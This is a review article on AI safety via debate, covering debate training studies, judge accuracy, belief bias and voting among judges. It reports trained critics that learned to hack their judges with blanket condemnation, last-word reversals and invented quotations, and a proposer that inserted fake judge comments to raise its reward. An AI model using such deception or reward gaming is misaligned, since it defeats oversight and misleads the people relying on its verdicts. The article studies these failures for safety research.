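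Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honestly trying to find the answer, but debate was designed for cases where the supervisor can't assume this. In the cooperative format, two deceptive models could agree on a false answer and leave the judge with no dispute to examine.

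## Training models to win debates

The 2018 proposal was a plan for training models, but nearly all the debaters described so far were only told to win, not trained to. Irving and colleagues call alignment "a training-time problem" because a system's behavior and incentives are hard to fix after training. In self-play, a debater that wins with a particular lie will keep facing copies of itself that are learning to refute that lie.

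A model that only follows instructions hasn't practiced debating or had a chance to learn which bad arguments the judge accepts. Training could make debates more informative, as both sides get better at finding evidence, or less informative, as they discover the judge's weaknesses.

Best-of-N does slightly more than instructions, but it can only choose among drafts the model would write anyway, and nothing carries over from one question to the next. Training, by contrast, can make a rare tactic common, and the model can apply a trick it learned on one question to all the others.

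### Debaters trained on hidden stories

Anthropic trained debaters in 2023, but this did not clearly make judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to find a significant gain, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used hard questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and hid the stories from the judge. The debaters were copies of Meta's small Llama 3 8B model, adapted to read a whole story at once. Each debate had two rounds. Both sides wrote at the same time in each round, so they could answer each other only in the second.

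The debater models first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches, most written by GPT-4 Turbo in Khan and colleagues' experiments and some by the human debaters at New York University. The models then learned from their own debates through a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to write the better one.

To get such pairs, the researchers had one debater write two versions of its opening speech and then two versions of its second speech after each opening, which produced four debates. The reward for a second speech was the judge's final confidence in the speaker's side, and the reward for an opening was the average of that confidence over the two debates that contained it.

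Standard DPO records only which response was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference:

target preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the two speeches. If the judge is 80% confident after one speech and 60% after the other, the target is a preference of about 80% for the better speech. If the judge's confidence is 80% and 78%, the target is only 53%, so the pair has little effect. The reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

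The judge was GPT-4 Turbo. Before training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. The researchers therefore trained it on about 1,600 verdicts by human judges from two earlier studies, though roughly 10% of those verdicts were wrong. They then froze it, so it never adapted to the new debaters. It was a much more capable model than the debaters, whose only advantage was that they could read the story.

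On 433 test questions, the fully trained debaters won 67% of their debates against versions from other stages of training. The debaters that had only imitated speeches won 31%. The judge was right 4 percentage points more often with fully trained debaters on both sides than with the imitators. The gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶).

Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in the same way. The judge then agreed with them about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but its accuracy did not improve. This is a fairer test of consultancy than Khan and colleagues' test, in which the judge agreed with consultants so often that it was bound to do badly.

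Debaters and consultants also learned different habits. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted fewer, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated their first. The researchers then had GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge, judge the speeches too. Its verdicts on how persuasive each version of the debaters was had a correlation of 0.98 with the trained judge's, compared with 0.51 for versions of the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge, while most of what the debaters had learned also worked on another.

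### What the opponent contributes

In debate, unlike in ordinary consultancy, the judge also reads a case for the other answer and criticism of the first case. To separate the effects of these two differences, Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger forms of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

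The table shows how often the judge was right, averaged over all stages of training. To divide the questions by difficulty, the researchers took the debate model after it had learned to imitate speeches and asked it which answer it would rather defend. It picked the correct answer to 66% of the questions, and these count as the easier ones.

| Format | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
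| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Ensembled consultancy corrects for a judge that is generally too trusting or too suspicious. It also helps when the evidence for one answer is much stronger. Double consultancy also lets the judge compare the two cases directly. Together, these two changes account for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate, and having an opponent accounts for the other two.

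Those two points came mostly from the harder questions, where debate was 3.7 points ahead of double consultancy, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones. Stronger debaters also made the judge significantly more accurate on both groups. Arnesen and colleagues find this encouraging, because gains limited to easy questions would have suggested that debate fails where people need it most. However, the division between harder and easier questions is rough, because it reflects what was difficult for a small model that hadn't been trained to answer questions.

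The researchers found little evidence that opponents helped the judge by refuting false claims. When they trained other models for single-round debates, where no one can reply, the judge was just as accurate as after two rounds. Studies with untrained debaters had also found that a second round didn't improve accuracy, possibly because those debaters had never learned to use it, but the result was the same with trained debaters.

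In one debate about why a family in a story is traveling through space, one debater says they are missionaries who want to colonize planets, and the other says they want to make money. In the second round, each begins by saying that the other's argument is "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. A judge who cannot read the story cannot easily tell which accusation is true.

Training against an opponent did make a difference. In a single round, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, which reads one speech for each answer, and the models differ only in whether they had an opponent in training. At first, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants, and all of these differences were significant except those involving the final consultants.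 Arnesen and colleagues suggest that debaters have less reason to make unsupported claims because these look worse next to well-supported ones.

Their result therefore supports debate as a way to train models to give useful evidence. But refutation seems to have had no effect on the judge, so the result doesn't support the 2018 proposal's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers also warn that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge, for instance with obfuscated arguments.

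### Better verdicts and better answers

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer, so the models never learned to choose one, and only the judge's verdicts could improve. But someone who trains a model through debate may care more about the answers it gives afterward, without a debate or a judge.

Helping the judge tell right answers from wrong ones and getting the model to give more right answers are separate goals, and a method can achieve one without the other. In their post about the 2026 training study at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. They would accept a critic that lies, as long as the answers become more accurate and the model that gives them behaves well.

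On this view, some of the judge's errors are less serious than others. Approving a wrong solution trains the model to repeat a mistake, but Elasky and colleagues point out that rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

### A critic that learned to condemn everything

In 2026, two researchers in MATS, a mentorship program for AI safety research, tested this distinction with their two mentors. In their debates, a proposer solves a mathematics problem without being assigned an answer, a critic attacks the solution, and a judge decides whether the solution is valid. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B played both proposer and critic, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

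One version of the debate ended after the critique. In a longer version, the proposer could reply, and the critic then had the last word. The team compared these with two ways of training the proposer alone. In one, the reward was the judge's verdict on the unopposed solution. The team calls this consultancy, although the proposer was free to argue for its own answer. In the other, the reward was based on known correct answers, which should give the best result training could reach. A run of 100 steps took about 51,000 debates and cost around $250.

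The proposer's solutions to new problems became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate did better than consultancy and worse than training with known answers, as the team had expected. When Qwen itself was the judge, the methods gave similar results, because Qwen could already recognize correct solutions almost perfectly.

In the longer debates, however, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. In these debates, it would first say that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its last statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. This judge hacking also worked on the Qwen judge, though more slowly and less often.

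It may seem odd that the solutions improved while the judge was rejecting correct ones. The explanation lies in how training uses the rewards. The algorithm generated eight attempts at each problem and compared each attempt's reward with the average for the group. A correct solution therefore doesn't have to win often. It only has to win more often than a wrong one. The following numbers are invented to show the effect, and assume that half of the attempts are correct:

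| | Before the critic hacks the judge | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a correct solution | 90% | 20% |
| Judge accepts a wrong solution | 30% | 5% |
| Accuracy of the judge's verdicts | 80% | 57.5% |
| Average reward of all attempts | 0.60 | 0.125 |
| Correct solution's reward above that average | 0.30 | 0.075 |

Although the judge has become much less accurate, training still favors correct solutions, just less strongly. If a judge rejects nearly everything, its accuracy even falls as the proposer improves, because more of the solutions it rejects are correct. The proposer should stop improving only if correct and wrong solutions become equally likely to win.

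The MATS team blames two incentives. The critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution and gets nothing for being honest, so it can win against a correct solution only by misleading the judge. The critic also speaks last. The team sees these as flaws in the rules and expects similar behavior from other models and on other tasks. The original proposal avoided the first problem, at least in theory, by letting both debaters give the same answer.

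The team suggests penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a criticism is unfounded, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. The team doesn't know whether such fixes would eventually make the rules reliable or whether the models would learn to exploit a new loophole after each one.

The team presents the runs as an illustration and lists several weaknesses. The published curves come from a single random seed, so another run might look different. The team had also spent more effort refining the instructions for debate than for consultancy, and it had not tested a critic that stays untrained while the proposer learns. Kenton and colleagues add that the problems were too easy for Qwen. They think this is why the team limited Qwen's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the model artificially weak.

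### Keeping the critic in check

The Google DeepMind study used similar roles but harder problems and stronger models. The debaters were versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The debaters at first solved slightly fewer problems than the judge but soon solved more.

Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while the accuracy of its solutions peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

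A critic slowed the judge's decline, and Kenton and colleagues found that the solutions then remained close to their best level. The highest accuracies on new problems were:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The researchers consider the stability of training more important. A developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that has to be stopped at the right moment would be risky.

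Debate therefore seems to have protected the judge in this study but misled it in the other. The most obvious difference is that the Google researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, and the accuracy of the solutions collapsed. If the critic always wins, correct solutions get no more reward than wrong ones, which probably explains why these solutions got worse while those in the MATS runs kept improving. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless something restrains the players. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

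The critic often pointed out steps that the solution had really skipped, but even with the limit it also quibbled about the wording of the problem and used bold type and capital letters to demand a rejection. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic regularly invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem.

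A rebuttal from the proposer made this weakened judge more reliable, and the solutions became nearly as accurate as they were with the normal judge and no rebuttal. A rebuttal added nothing with the normal judge. Later rounds may therefore matter in training when the judge is weak. Arnesen and colleagues found no use for a second round, but their judge was much stronger.

### When rewards override instructions

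Kenton and colleagues also showed that a debater's instructions are a poor guide to its behavior after training. By default, they told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic told to argue against every solution. If they had only instructed the critic without training it, they would have found it far more honest than it became.

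In another set of runs, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, but the rewards overrode this instruction. The proposer obeyed at first, though it sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. During training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its highest accuracy was close to that of a proposer with normal instructions. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. The researchers call this a mild test, because an instruction to mislead is probably easier to unlearn than deception a model has learned through training.

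The study also gives some evidence on whether training stabilizes, as hoped in the 2018 proposal. The researchers made proposers and critics from different stages of training play each other. Both improved at first, but neither improved consistently after about 40% of the training. The players showed no sign of repeatedly abandoning and relearning the same strategies. However, the critic still exaggerated after training had stabilized, so stability does not guarantee honesty.

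One reason may be that persuading a judge of the truth is hard to learn. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using known answers. It learned fairly well when they rewarded it for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The critic could evidently learn to recognize errors, but its arguments may have changed the judge's verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for it to learn to persuade.

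### Does the critic need training at all?

If an untrained critic works as well as a trained one, developers could avoid much of the judge hacking by not training the critic. The research group Arcadia Alignment investigated this in 2026, using best-of-N as a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then scored the resulting debates. The researchers could vary how strictly they selected solutions, critiques and rebuttals, and see how each choice affected accuracy.

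On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but its solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this loss of accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques, as a substitute for training the critic, made almost no further difference. The same was true of visual puzzles and formal proofs. But the main experiment had only 28 problems, so it could have missed a small benefit.

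The Google researchers trained models and reached the opposite conclusion, that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. In their preliminary runs, using a fixed critic worked no better than using none, and sometimes worse.

Both findings could be right, because a proposer can gradually learn during training to exploit what a fixed critic misses on every problem, while best-of-N only chooses among solutions to one problem at a time. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and plans to compare its results with full training runs. Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, which could have let the critic avoid attacking correct solutions, but this did not improve on training without a critic either.

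## What judges bring to a debate

The critics in these training runs won by exploiting weaknesses in model judges. People have weaknesses too. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried in particular about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits their existing beliefs, whether or not the argument is valid. If Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. His argument may even depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not.

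The complexity theory behind debate suggests that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. Irving and colleagues did not know whether people are above that level. In case they are not, the researchers suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, improving the instructions, training the judges, or finding out which questions people cannot judge reliably. They also expected skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's bias, which would help the judge only if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

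False intuitions contributed to some of the wrong verdicts in the New York University debates, but those judges began with almost no opinion about the stories. To test the worry raised in 2018, researchers needed judges who already had opinions about the subject being debated.

### People who started with true or false beliefs

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments with people and more than 40 with language models. They chose ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote a true and a false general statement about each. They also wrote ten narrower questions about each development, each with a true and a false answer.

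One question is about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true answer is that the government banned them, which held back an existing market. The false answer is that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. Someone who doubts that reliable supersonic aircraft exist is more likely to choose the false answer. In the experiments with people, general and specific beliefs matched about two-thirds of the time.

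Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question in three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Each had to argue consistently with the general statement on its side. In the supersonic debate, the honest debater pointed out that the Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the dishonest one had to insist that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner. This rule kept them from drifting toward the same position, but it committed the dishonest debater to a larger falsehood.

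Every participant judged a single debate or consultancy, and most gave an answer and a confidence rating both before and after it. About half began with the false general belief. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507, after removing those who failed an attention check or rushed, and some others at random to balance the two groups. The five experiments differed in what the participants did:

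- read a debate and answered the same question again
- read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic
- questioned a single consultant
- read a debate and discussed it with other people
- read a debate and discussed it with two language models

Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet their average confidence rose more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

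Most of the gain came from people who held the false general belief. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the accuracy of those with the true belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own, and the first group had more room to improve. The result is encouraging because some people gave up a false belief, but more than half of those who started with one still chose the wrong answer after the debate.

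People who answered a different question after the debate were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak because the result was not significantly better than chance.

### Counting the judges who changed sides

A judge's final accuracy reflects both what they already knew and what the debate taught them. The study can separate the two because it recorded answers before and after the debate. The table shows how many judges switched in each direction. For the models, it shows how many verdicts switched, since a single model judged every debate.

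| Judge and format | Right before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 38 of 92 | 19 | 4 | 53 |
| People, consultancy | 41 of 80 | 16 | 18 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 168 of 198 | 13 | 2 | 179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 162 of 190 | 5 | 17 | 150 |

Claude Sonnet 4 started at 85% accuracy as a judge and finished at 79%, a net loss of 12 right answers. Human judges had a net gain of 15 right answers, though their final accuracy was much lower, at 58%.

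With human judges, the second debater helped mainly by keeping people who were already right from changing their answers. Consultants talked people out of 18 of 41 right answers (44%), while debates did so for only 4 of 38 (11%). Consultants corrected about the same share of wrong answers (16 of 39, or 41%) as debates did (19 of 54, or 35%).

Even the change in accuracy can mislead, because it depends on how many judges are right at the start. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up 17 of its 162 right answers, the same 10.5% as people. People still gained overall because more than half of them began with a wrong answer, so there were more mistakes to correct. If people had started at Claude's 85.3% and switched at the rates they actually did, their accuracy afterward would have been

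0.853 × (1 − 0.105) + 0.147 × 0.352 ≈ 0.815

This would have been a fall of about four points. It is only an illustration, because people might switch at different rates on questions that most of them could already answer. But it means that the opposite results for people and Claude don't prove that people are better at judging debates. Claude did correct a smaller share of its mistakes than people did, 5 of 28, though these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

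### Mixed results for model judges

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, but the drop was not significant at the 5% level after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses (p = 0.068). Gemini 3 Flash improved from 92.9% to 96.0%, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, but none of these three changes was significant.

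Three small open models became less accurate as judges, although only the fall for Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. Much of the problem was that these judges tended to side with whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when it read the honest debater's argument first and 27.3% when it read it second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. The judges' accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how good the arguments were.

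The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had few false beliefs for a debate to correct. The researchers therefore also instructed each model to hold either the true or the false general belief. Under these instructions, GPT-5.2's overall accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 52.5%, because it rose from 86.4% to 99.5% with the true belief but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved even with the false belief, from 3.5% to 20.2%.

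Telling a model to believe something is a poor substitute for the model actually believing it. The models were told to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept the false belief may only have been following the first part of its instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that they wrote the statements themselves, without expert review, and that the larger models were not much weaker than the debaters.

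### Claims that people already argue about

Most participants in the 2026 study probably didn't care much about mirror life or supersonic aircraft. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on Covid, a subject that had divided the public. The researchers selected 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 with skeptical ones from 650 candidates. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, with sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions.

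| Judges' views | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper reports that final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for skeptics. Compared with their own earlier answers, both groups gained about seven points from debate. The difference between the groups came from consultancy, which made people with mainstream views less accurate. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. The 2026 study also found that judges were less likely to abandon right answers when a debater had an opponent.

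The study was a milder test of belief bias than its subject suggests. Before the debates, skeptics were almost as accurate as the other group, so their general views did little to mislead them on these claims. The mask claim shows how this can happen, since someone who trusts masks in general might wrongly reject it.

### Confidence before and after

If strongly held beliefs are harder to change, debate should help confident judges less. In the 2026 study, people who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than the others, but the difference was not significant. The Covid study found the same tendency among people who started with a wrong answer. Debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence, the kind of judge Irving and colleagues worried about.

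A judge's confidence after a debate could help identify which verdicts to trust, as the 2018 paper suggested. Carro and colleagues combined data from several of their experiments and found that people were right 61.3% of the time, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0%, and only 27.6% of verdicts met it. In the story debates by Khan and colleagues, where judges could rely on verified quotations, 94% of the verdicts with at least 75% confidence were correct.

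The Covid study measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is considerably worse.

When a model judge had been assigned a belief, its confidence could be misleading. In the experiments with panels of model judges, agreeing with the assigned belief raised a judge's confidence by about 10 points, while being right raised it by 3.5. Judges with a false belief were therefore more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, and a supervisor who kept only their confident verdicts would have kept the wrong ones.

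### Pooling several judges

Carro and colleagues also tested the suggestion to use a majority vote. After collecting the data, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) afterward, a significant improvement. When they gave more confident people more weight, the count was 33 before and 47 afterward. This was the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people, but only two groups better than a simple vote.

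The gain of 19 points looks much larger than what individuals achieved, but this is partly how voting works. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, then

chance that the majority is right = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters when individual accuracy is above 50% and less accurate when it is below, so voting can help only once the debate has led most people to the right answer. If individual accuracy rises from 45% to 58%, a gain of 13 points, the majority's accuracy rises from 42.5% to 61.9%, a gain of about 19 points. The people in the voting groups did gain 13 points individually, so the votes may have done little more than amplify that improvement.

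Discussing the debate did not help people any further. In the groups that did so, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

Among models, pooling judges helped only when the judges differed. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two were assigned one belief and the third the opposite. Judges who disagreed with the majority after the debate changed their answers in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from several models, but these judges also had different demographic profiles, so either kind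 of diversity could explain the gain. Adding more copies of the same model did not help, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Debaters who argue for what they believe

Debaters have beliefs too, in the sense that a model may consistently favor one answer. A debater that has to defend a wrong answer may believe it, and may then argue as sincerely as its opponent.

In their 2025 study of moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, Carro and colleagues let models choose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who seemed likely to disagree with them. For example, a model that put duty before retribution might read that its judge was vindictive and approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favor, but they rarely abandoned their own view when given no description. A debater that is free to choose its answer may therefore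 choose the one it expects the judge to accept. Irving and colleagues hoped that it would choose the truth, but that depends on what the judge is inclined to believe.

The models won more often when they defended their own view, which Carro and colleagues see as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge, another model, may simply have shared the debaters' opinions. Although told to be objective, it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models debated or which side each defended. Its verdicts seem to have depended more on its own opinions than on the arguments.

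This also matters for questions with correct answers, because models trained on similar data may share a mistake. The debater assigned the correct answer would then have to argue against its own belief to a judge who shares it.

### Can a model stand in for a person?

Model judges are cheap and fast, so many of the experiments used only them. How well they substitute for human judges seems to depend on the task. When Khan and colleagues hid a story from human and model judges, the people were more accurate in every format. In the 2026 study, the larger models were more accurate than people before and after the debates, because they already knew most of the answers. In the Covid study, GPT-4o and people were almost equally accurate after debates, at 69.8% and 70.1%.

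Two judges can be equally accurate and still reach different verdicts. When GPT-4o judged the same debates as the people in the Covid study, it agreed with them 67.9% of the time. That is only moderately higher than the 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) expected from two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. When the researchers gave GPT-4o personas that matched the participants' backgrounds and beliefs about Covid, its accuracy rose to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with people fell slightly, to 66.1%.

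We therefore can't learn from experiments with only model judges whether debate would help people, or how much. This limit applies to the small or absent benefit that Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 when nothing was hidden from the judge, and to the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, who based their cooperative format on mediation between people but tested it only on model judges. People might gain more from a debate than these models did because they know less at the start, or gain less because they can't follow the argument. Elasky and colleagues also relied on a model, Claude Opus, to explain their results. It reviewed the transcripts to see how the judges had reached their verdicts, and no person checked a sample of its labels.

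Debate would still be open to manipulation if people were the judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetoric aimed at cognitive biases shifted the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it. Few of them recognized which side had used it.

Results from model judges are still relevant when a model will do the judging. Training runs can need tens of thousands of verdicts, far more than people could give. Irving and colleagues expected this in 2018 and proposed training a model to predict human verdicts, then showing some debates to both the model and people to measure how closely they agree. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts, but the later training studies on mathematics problems did not. The critics in those later studies learned to mislead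 the judges, and nobody has tested whether the same tactics would work on people.

Researchers who can't afford many human judges could still learn more from their experiments. They could ask the model judge for its answer before the debate and report the switches in both directions. They could present every debate in both orders to identify judges that, like Gemma, favor the first argument. They could also have people judge a sample of the same debates to find out whether debates that mislead the model also mislead people.
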